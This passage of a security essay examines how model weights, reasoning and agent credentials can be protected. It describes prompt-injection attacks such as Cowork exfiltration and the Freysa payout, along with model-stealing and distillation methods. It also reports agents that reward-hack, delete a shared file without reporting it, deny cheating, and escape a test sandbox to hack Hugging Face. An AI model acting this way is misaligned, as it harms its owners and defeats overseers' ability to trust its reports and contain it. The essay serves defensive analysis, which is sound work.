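Anthropic's protections of May 2025 resemble SL3, with an important exception. They cover criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to systems that process the weights. They don't cover employees who have or can request such access, or state-backed groups that specifically target the company. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a later version of the company's safety policy requires protection against insiders, and recommends that the whole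 industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a lower standard, Security Level 2+, for misuse risks. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, this level combines RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Thiergart and colleagues want to make SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029. They plan for attacks by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft puts weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved code. They also identify gaps in current chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, memory isolation depends on the main processor, and an attacker might combine several individually approved operations to leak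 data.

These documents contain targets and companies' descriptions of their own controls, which are weaker evidence than an outside test. Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed an early design of its 2025 controls and suggested important improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description would help attackers. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it removed passages from the public version partly for this reason.

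The threat has also changed since RAND defined the levels. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, AI models' growing skill at hacking was the main reason for the changes in Anthropic's own report, including those to its appendix on weight security. If AI lets a criminal group attack as capably as a state agency, a developer needs SL4 to stop a group that SL3 was meant to stop.

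Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that someone can pass on a training method in a brief conversation, so a developer can't protect it by locking up a single file.

### Weights on a customer's machine

Some customers want to run a model on their own computers, for speed or to keep their data in the building. The customer then becomes the host operator and has physical access to the server.

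With attested hardware, the owner could deliver encrypted weights and release the key only to an approved loader in a TEE on the customer's server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this use in their design. In principle, the customer could then run the model without being able to read its weights. But commercial TEEs are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and here the customer, who might try to steal the weights, has physical access to the server.

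A customer who hosts the model could use TEE.fail, one of the hardware attacks from autumn 2025, to make an unprotected machine pass attestation. A model's owner who relied on the attestation report would then send the key to that machine. Checking that the server is in a known data centre doesn't help, because the data centre belongs to the customer. Attestation on a customer's premises may still stop a careless employee or a remote intruder, but it shouldn't reassure an owner who distrusts the customer.

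Most of the other protections disappear as well. The customer controls the network, so the owner can't enforce a traffic limit. The owner can refuse to release the key again, but can't take back weights the customer has already copied. The customer can keep the encrypted file for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

Another approach is to modify the model so that the customer never receives all of it in readable form. A small but essential part runs in a TEE or on the owner's server, and the rest runs on the customer's ordinary GPUs. This protects the model only if the hidden part is hard to replace. The customer has everything else, can see the hidden part's inputs and outputs, and might train a substitute. A convincing test would give an attacker the exposed part and measure how much less training it takes to complete the model than to build a similar one from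 scratch.

### An agent that tries to copy its own weights

An agent might try to copy the weights of the model it runs on, either because an attacker has taken control of it or because training gave the model goals its developer did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct kind of insider threat. They say the defences largely overlap with those against hostile states, and their first draft contains none designed specifically for this threat.

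An agent in an ordinary sandbox uses a model much as any other customer does, by sending text to the provider and getting text back. To reach the weights, it would have to break out of the sandbox and then into the provider's servers, where it would face the same protections as a human intruder.

An agent that works for the developer may have much more access. If it administers the servers, it may control some of the protections itself:

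| Protection | When it fails against an agent that administers the servers |
|---|---|
| Keys released only to an approved program | The agent can edit the key policy, or change the program before its approval |
| Narrow interface | The agent can log in to the machines behind it, unless a TEE protects their memory |
| Approval by two people | The agent can approve requests itself or change the approval system |
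| Traffic limit set in software | The agent can raise the limit |
| Traffic limit enforced by hardware | A person replaces or reconfigures the equipment for the agent |

A second approval adds little if it comes from another agent that runs on the same model, since both may have the same fault or follow the same planted instruction. In 2025, Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Anthropic's procedure for access to weights is stronger in this respect because it requires a physical security key, which an agent would have to persuade an employee to use.

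Limiting traffic out of the company also doesn't prevent copying within it. An agent might copy the weights to another of the company's servers, where fewer people are watching. The draft SL5 standard partly addresses this by limiting traffic out of each weight enclave, even to the rest of the company's isolated network. AI models run their research experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

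A stolen copy also needs GPUs to run on. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of a B200 GPU as 183 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would need at least six. A developer that tracks what its GPUs are running therefore has a second chance to find a copy inside the company. This works only if the agent can't alter those records, so people outside its control have to keep them, along with the key policy and the traffic limit settings.

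## How much does using a resource reveal about it?

Even if nobody can copy a program from the server it runs on, users may be able to work it out from its answers. Suppose a server computes the secret function f(x) = 3x + 5. A customer who knows that f is a straight line asks for f(0) and gets 5, then asks for f(1) and gets 8. The intercept is 5 and the slope is 8 − 5 = 3, so two queries reveal the whole function and the customer no longer needs the server.

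The customer's prior knowledge matters here, because someone who knows nothing about f can draw infinitely many curves through any two points.

Other functions reveal almost nothing. If a server compares each input with a secret 64-bit number and answers only yes or no, each "no" rules out just one of 2⁶⁴ possibilities. At a million guesses per second, finding the number would take about 292,000 years on average. Designers of digital signatures likewise aim to prevent someone who has collected a great many signatures from working out the key. Hiding a function's description protects only what its answers don't reveal, so it works well for a signing key but doesn't help with a straight line.

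### Models recovered from their answers

Machine-learning models fall somewhere between the two. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services that ran customers' models and answered queries about them. The services returned a label, such as "will repay the loan", along with a precise confidence value. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the confidence p depends on the inputs x₁ to x_d as follows:

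p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

The model consists of the weights w₁ to w_d and the constant β. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β,

which is the straight line again, with more inputs. It has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 answers are usually enough to find them.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's, then recovered them through the ordinary query interface. Each copy matched the original on every input they tested.

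| Service | Type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, census data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit data | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree, survey data | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

BigML's minimum charge for 1,000 queries was between $0.10 and $5, depending on the subscription, so the largest of these thefts would have cost about $0.40 to $20.

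A large language model has far too many weights for this method, but part of one can still leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models. A language model reduces its input to h numbers, where h is the model's width, and the last layer turns those into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand. The scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, and enough of them reveal both h and the last layer.

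| OpenAI model | What Carlini and colleagues recovered | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada and babbage | Widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and the entire last layer | Under $20 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | The width only | Under $200 (estimate for the entire layer: under $2,000) |

In tests on six open models with publicly known widths, the method was off by at most one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

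The attack needed an interface that reported token probabilities or let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI had approved in advance the extraction of its layers. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The last layer is a small part of a model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists two other components that researchers had recovered: the procedure for choosing the next token and some of the prompts used in fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues also prove that, for models of the usual design, nobody can recover even the last layer exactly from the scores, because different weights can produce identical scores.

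### Training an imitator

Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for when outsiders do this covertly, usually in breach of the terms set by the teacher's developer.

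| | Copying the weights | Training an imitator |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes | Access to the files or the server's memory | Ordinary access, many answers, and a model and GPUs to train |
| What it produces | The same model | A different model that performs similarly on the tasks it was trained on |
| Effect of encrypted memory | Makes copying harder | None |
| The developer's safety training | Comes with the copy, though the thief can try to remove it | Mostly stays behind |

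A limit on outgoing traffic doesn't help much either. At 4 bytes per token, a billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, which would pass through a limit of one megabyte per second in about 67 minutes. The answers also look like normal traffic, because they are what the service sells.

Anthropic published two sets of figures in 2026 for companies that it says distilled Claude without permission. The first is in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February) and the second is in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September). An exchange is one request and its answer.

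| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
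| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. This count overlaps with the figure in the table.

Some of these exchanges began with people who did not know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of them for training. One customer's requests contained live credentials from several large companies. An owner who lets an agent read a password may therefore disclose it to a company the owner has never dealt with.

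Anthropic identified these companies from its own records and has a commercial interest in the matter. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory, naming six companies and putting the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. Their details need some caution, because the models they say DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year. Researchers had also rebutted accusations against DeepSeek before new ones followed in 2026. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model improved, although Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

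Distillers especially want a model's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, which providers usually hide or summarise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that extracted such reasoning. The operators did this by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

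### A program that anyone can run and nobody can understand

All these models ran on somebody else's server. It would be more convenient to give people a scrambled program that they could run themselves without learning how it works. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. The ideal version would guarantee that anyone with the scrambled code could efficiently work out only what they could also learn by querying a server that runs it.

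Barak and colleagues proved in 2001, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, that no method can achieve this for every program. They constructed functions that give up a secret when somebody hands them a program that computes the same function. A simplified version looks like this, where `a` and `b` are long random strings:

```
function F(input):
    if input == a:
        return b
    if input is a program and input(a) == b:
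        return secret
    return 0
```

To get the secret, someone who can only send queries to F would have to guess `a`, or write a program that turns `a` into `b` without knowing either string. Someone who has F's code can give F a copy of itself. F runs the copy on `a`, gets `b`, and returns the secret. This works even if the code is scrambled, because the scrambled program still turns `a` into `b`. Having the code therefore reveals something that no realistic number of queries would.

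The full proof is more complicated, partly because a program may be too large to fit into its own input. For programs written as fixed circuits, the proof uses one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that these functions exist, but they would have to exist if a general obfuscator did, so the proof does not need to assume them.

The theorem doesn't rule out hiding particular programs. For example, a login system can store a hash of a strong password instead of the password, and anyone who reads its code can check guesses but can't log in.

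Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same answers, such as one that calculates 3x + 5 and another that calculates 3(x + 2) − 1, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of them was obfuscated. This hides how a program calculates its answers only to the extent that another program of the same size could calculate them differently. If every program for a function reveals the secret, as with F, the guarantee doesn't protect the secret.

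Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve this weaker goal for all programs of practical size, if four problems are hard:

- **SXDH:** a problem about pairs of algebraic groups, of a kind that cryptographers build from elliptic curves.
- **Learning With Errors:** the problem of noisy equations that also underlies much of homomorphic encryption.
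- **Learning Parity with Noise:** a similar problem in which most equations are exact and a small fraction are wrong.
- **A simple random generator:** telling its output from true randomness, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of a shorter random input.

The proof holds only if each problem can withstand much longer attacks than cryptographers usually require. A large quantum computer would break the first assumption. The construction is also far too slow for a program the size of a language model.

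Even ideal obfuscation would not protect the function 3x + 5, because whoever has the program can run it twice, and two outputs determine a linear function. They could also run it as often as they liked, since nobody would be there to count the runs or refuse them. General protection therefore relies on keeping the code from the user, either in special hardware or with another party. Homomorphic encryption also needs another party, because someone other than the user has to hold the key that decrypts the result.

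### When permitted operations combine

A resource can also leak through an interface whose operations all look safe. In *On the Security of PKCS#11* (2003), Clulow examined the interface that many key-holding devices follow, and showed that a program could combine permitted operations to obtain a key marked as sensitive, without opening the device or breaking the encryption.

In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo and colleagues tested 17 commercial devices. Their software worked out which operations each device supported, searched a mathematical model of it for dangerous combinations of those operations, and tried those combinations on the real device. Nine devices were vulnerable. The other eight were safe from these attacks only because their makers had removed a great deal of functionality.

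The repair restricted which roles a key can combine, and it needed no new cryptography. Bortolozzo and colleagues built a secure configuration into a software version of such a device and checked it with their tool. Each operation was harmless alone, so a designer could find the flaw only by examining the operations together.

Much the same happened to hidden reasoning in 2026. Claude's interface returned a sealed reference to the reasoning, which customers could send back to let the model continue its work. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek used these references in new sessions to make Claude write out the reasoning in full. The reference hid the text from customers, but they could still send it to a model that could read it.

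Both large providers have since restricted how customers can reuse sealed reasoning. Anthropic no longer lets new accounts change the text that came before the reasoning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI drops the reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

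### Limiting what the answers reveal

**Query limits.** A limit of one query would protect f(x) = 3x + 5 from a single customer, but two customers could pool their answers. Distillers do this on a large scale. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges per day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests came from more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 per account per day. A person with a coding agent can easily send more than that, so a limit low enough to stop Xiaomi would have stopped ordinary customers too.

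Limits work better if accounts are hard to get. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, which adds a step for legitimate users. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) described a similar trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

**Coarser answers.** Suppose the server rounds f(x) to the nearest hundred. A customer who asks for f(1,000,000) gets 3,000,000 instead of 3,000,005, which still reveals the slope. The customer can also work out the 5, because the rounded answer jumps from 0 to 100 at x = 15, where 3x + 5 reaches 50. Rounding made the customer send more queries but didn't keep the function secret. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues used only the labels, without confidence values, and could still build copies that matched more than 99% of inputs for several types of model, with up to 100 times more queries.

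For language models, the usual coarse answer is a summary of the reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that this offers little protection. They had a weak model write approximate reasoning from the summaries and final answers, then trained an imitator on it. Next they trained the imitator with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. The imitator improved about as much as one trained on the full reasoning.

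OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests on coding and defensive security, according to O'Shei. Student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible, because Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries before training on them and used small models and mathematics problems. If their result holds for larger models, summaries make distillation less convenient but do not prevent it.

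Summaries also have a drawback for customers. O'Shei objects that people who run agents need the reasoning itself to notice when an agent has stopped following orders.

**Noise.** The server could add a random error to each answer. If the error is typically about 2, a customer can reduce it to about 0.2 by asking for f(0) 100 times and averaging the answers. The server can prevent this by always giving the same wrong answer to the same question, but the customer can then ask about many different inputs and fit a line through the results.

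Noise works much better for a statistic about many people, because the answer depends only slightly on any one of them. *Differential privacy* limits this dependence by requiring that changing one person's record alter the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose a database reports average salaries, caps each salary at 100,000 and uses ε = 1. The standard method typically adds an error of about 10,000 to the average of ten employees, which makes it almost useless, but only about 10 to the average of 10,000 employees. Each further query adds to the total ε, so the owner still has to stop answering at some point.

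A language model has no such advantage, since the customer and the imitator want the same thing from the answer. Javaheri and colleagues tested a defence that alters a model's output to make it worse training data for an imitator. The three strengths they tested reduced the protected model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Imitators did worse immediately after distillation at all three strengths, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder versions almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. The strongest version had a lasting effect, mainly because it made the protected model a very bad teacher.

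The three US agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but if the provider wrongly suspects a customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

**Monitoring.** Providers also look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common distillation method also has harmless uses, so a single request is weak evidence of distillation. Distillers also mix their traffic with other people's. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and sent distillation requests and ordinary customers' requests through the same network.

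Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. A 99% reduction would shrink a campaign of 151 million exchanges to about 1.5 million, still ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests. Anthropic may charge customers for requests it blocks.

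Semafor reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that stopping distillation is ultimately a technical question. Javaheri and colleagues are less hopeful about defences that act on single answers. A provider could leave steps out of a mathematical proof to make it less useful for training, but a mathematician who asked for the proof would need those steps too. They think defences that consider many requests together are more promising. Those defences can also lead distillers to target other models instead. Zhipu gave up trying to distill the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model after the model's safeguards got in the way, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

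## Which attacks on agents does hiding the resource stop, and which remain?

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, describes an attack on an agent that manages its owner's email. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. If the agent holds the token for the mail account, the attacker can either steal the token or give the agent orders. Keeping the token in a broker prevents the theft, because the agent can't reveal a token it doesn't have. The agent can still be told to forward the messages, since its job requires it to read and send mail.

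| What the attacker wants | If the agent holds the token | If a broker holds the token |
|---|---|---|
| To open the mailbox from another computer | Possible | Impossible |
| To keep reading mail after the agent stops | Possible until the token expires or the owner revokes it | Impossible, unless the agent has changed the account's settings |
| To have old messages forwarded | Possible | Possible |
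| To send mail in the owner's name | Possible | Possible |
| To delete the mailbox | Possible if the token allows it | Possible if the broker passes on deletions |

The broker still makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to act through the agent, using the agent's tools, while the agent is running. The broker can also record every request. But a single forwarded message may be enough for the attacker. Mailboxes also receive password-reset links for other accounts, so an attacker who can make the agent forward mail may get into accounts whose credentials the broker never held.

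### Attacks that need the secret itself

Hiding a credential from the agent reduces leaks into logs, because the token never enters the agent's transcript, error messages or tool results. Those records can still contain the mail the agent read, and a carelessly written broker could record the token in its own logs.

Hiding a credential from an agent prevents prompt injection from stealing it, provided the agent can't reach a second copy. This holds however persuasive the instructions are, and whether they come from a stranger or from a user who has been fooled. It doesn't prevent theft of the data the agent works with. The agent has to read an email to answer it, so a planted instruction can make it send out anything in that email, including a password that a colleague once mentioned.

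A broker also reduces reuse of the credential after the session, since the attacker leaves without a working token. But changes the agent made during the session can outlast it. An agent allowed to change account settings could set up automatic forwarding, and one allowed to create access keys could create one for the attacker. An owner who hides a credential should therefore also withhold the operations that produce new ones.

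Planted text can also remain after a session ends. Kim and colleagues list poisoning of an agent's memory as a separate kind of attack, and Anthropic warns that an injection in a memory file or a long-running agent's stored state returns each time the agent starts. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the successful prompt in the company's internal chat, and somebody pointed out that some of its agents read that chat. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

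### How often does injection succeed?

The remaining attacks matter because injection works against leading models. In a contest that Gray Swan reported on in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 injection attempts against 13 of these models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The goals of the attacks include data theft and ransomware. Among the 22 models on its leaderboard, attack success rates ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%.

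| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 39.0% | GLM-5.3, 37.1% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |

PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises how well its attacks work, so the rates are probably higher than an average attacker would achieve. The comparisons between models are more useful, because they show that a newer model can be much safer than its predecessor, about as safe, or less safe.

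Even a low rate is a problem for an agent that reads outside text all day. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 91%.

Attack attempts are correlated, because a model that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones. On Gray Swan's earlier benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at a rate of 0.1% per attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 9.5%, but the measured figure was 5–6%, even though the attackers could adapt.

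An attack success rate of zero can also mislead. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with an automatic check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this particular agent that succeeded about 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. The attack never asked the model to do anything harmful. Blocking every attack in 72 known scenarios is weak evidence that an agent will resist an attack designed afterward, so it makes sense to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the agent.

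### Claude Cowork and the attacker's own key

Hiding a credential does not by itself stop harmful calls that the agent has permission to make. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (January 2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's Cowork, then in preview, that uploads a user's files to the attacker's own Anthropic account (see also Willison, 2026).

In PromptArmor's demonstration, which used the small model Claude Haiku, the stolen file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. In a second test, PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better, to send out customer records.

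Cowork kept the user's credentials in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, and none leaked. The attacker didn't need them, because the malicious file supplied the attacker's own key and the proxy checked only the destination.

Anthropic concluded that an entry in the proxy's list of allowed addresses is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, which was its earlier view. Each entry lets the agent use every function available at that address, so allowing Anthropic's API also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. A reference to a single operation, such as asking the model a question, would have granted much less authority.

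Anthropic's fix is a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. The fix covers only one address, so anyone who adds a file-sharing site or a code repository to the list of allowed addresses also has to consider whose account could receive the data.

### Freysa

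An agent had already lost its money to the same weakness in 2024. Freysa was a public game in which an agent controlled a prize fund and had instructions never to release it. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message and try to persuade it to release the fund. According to Willison (2024), the game began on 22 November, 195 people sent 482 messages, and the price per message rose to $444.36. The agent's instructions and source code were public. The winning message convinced the agent that its function for paying out money was for receiving money, and the agent transferred the whole fund.

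The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* puts the prize at $47,316.05, while Willison puts it at about $45,000. The prize was in ether, a cryptocurrency, so a change in the exchange rate could explain the difference.

The winner never needed the key to the fund. Only one message in 482 succeeded, but it emptied the fund because a single call could transfer the entire balance.

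Models have become harder to persuade since then, but not reliably. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the agent nearly always obeyed a harmful request that came from the user. A broker would have protected the cloud credentials in that exercise, but not Freysa's fund, because Freysa's agent was authorized to make payments.

An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate kind of attack, in which an outsider supplies, for example, a false value for a payment. An agent that pays invoices could then send money to the wrong account without disobeying its owner. Kenney and colleagues' ratings of the Corvic vault fit this pattern, since the largest remaining risk was excessive permissions.

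### Agents that cheat within their permissions

An agent can also misuse its permissions when nobody is attacking it. In reward hacking, an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the check on its work instead of doing the work properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Hiding a credential could not have prevented this, because the agent needed to be able to delete files.

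The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Some of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
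| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. An owner therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in another UK evaluation took unauthorised actions online.

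Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked. A strict warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning than without one. The agents also switched from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. Hiding an answer key works better than forbidding its use, but the agent may then look for the key.

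Hiding is harder still when agents work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. So an owner who hides the tests should also remove successful cheats from any record that other agents can read.

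Users' reports suggest that stolen secrets are a small part of the trouble agents cause. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from public posts and classifies 622 as destructive actions and 49 as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified these reports, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a leaked key. The true ratio could be very different, but a broker alone would have prevented few of the destructive actions.

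### When the agent attacks the boundary

All this assumes the agent stays within its sandbox, and some agents have not. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluators had withheld the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, so the agents went looking for them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days.

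Results published in December 2026 show that such agents can defeat a strong boundary. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

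| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which customers can't do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a customer's agent could break into a well-defended company.

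A broker on an ordinary company network that the agent's sandbox can also reach is one more machine the agent could attack. If the broker's secrets are worth more than a few hundred dollars, the cost of running a model capable of the attack would hardly deter someone who had one without its safeguards. The broker needs a boundary that holds even when the agent is the attacker and lets through very few kinds of request, and someone needs to watch for attempts to breach it.

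GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test. A model's ability to break a boundary is separate from its tendency to try, and a hijacked agent may have the ability without the tendency. Both can change with the next model, whereas a company may keep the same broker for years.

### The host operator and the broker

A broker only changes which host operator can read the credential. If the broker runs on the agent's machine, that machine's operator can still read the credential. If the broker runs on another machine, that machine's operator can read the credential instead. The operator of the agent's machine then can't read it, but can still read the mail and alter the agent's requests. A trusted execution environment reduces both risks, but the hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026 exposed limits to its protection.

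Compromise of the broker is a risk that hiding creates. Suppose a company has 40 agents with five secrets each, and each agent has a 2% chance per year of leaking all of its secrets. The company can expect to lose

40 × 5 × 0.02 = 4 secrets per year.

Suppose a company has 40 agents, each holding five different secrets and each with a 2% chance per year of being compromised. It can expect to lose 200 × 0.02 = 4 secrets a year. Moving all 200 secrets to a broker with a 1% chance per year of being compromised halves the expected loss to 200 × 0.01 = 2, but makes the worst case more likely. Without the broker, if the agents fail independently, the company has a leak in about 55% of years (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), usually of five or ten secrets. With the broker, it has a leak in only 1% of years, but each leak exposes all 200 secrets.

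On average, a broker helps only if it is less likely to fail than a single agent. This is plausible, since a broker can be a small program that doesn't follow instructions found in documents. But a broker is also a far more attractive target, and a well-tested sandbox around the agent doesn't protect against bugs in the broker. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products had held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed in the Cowork case.

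In March 2026, attackers compromised the LiteLLM gateway, where companies kept their keys. Because their code ran inside the gateway, they didn't need to trick an agent or get a request past a policy.

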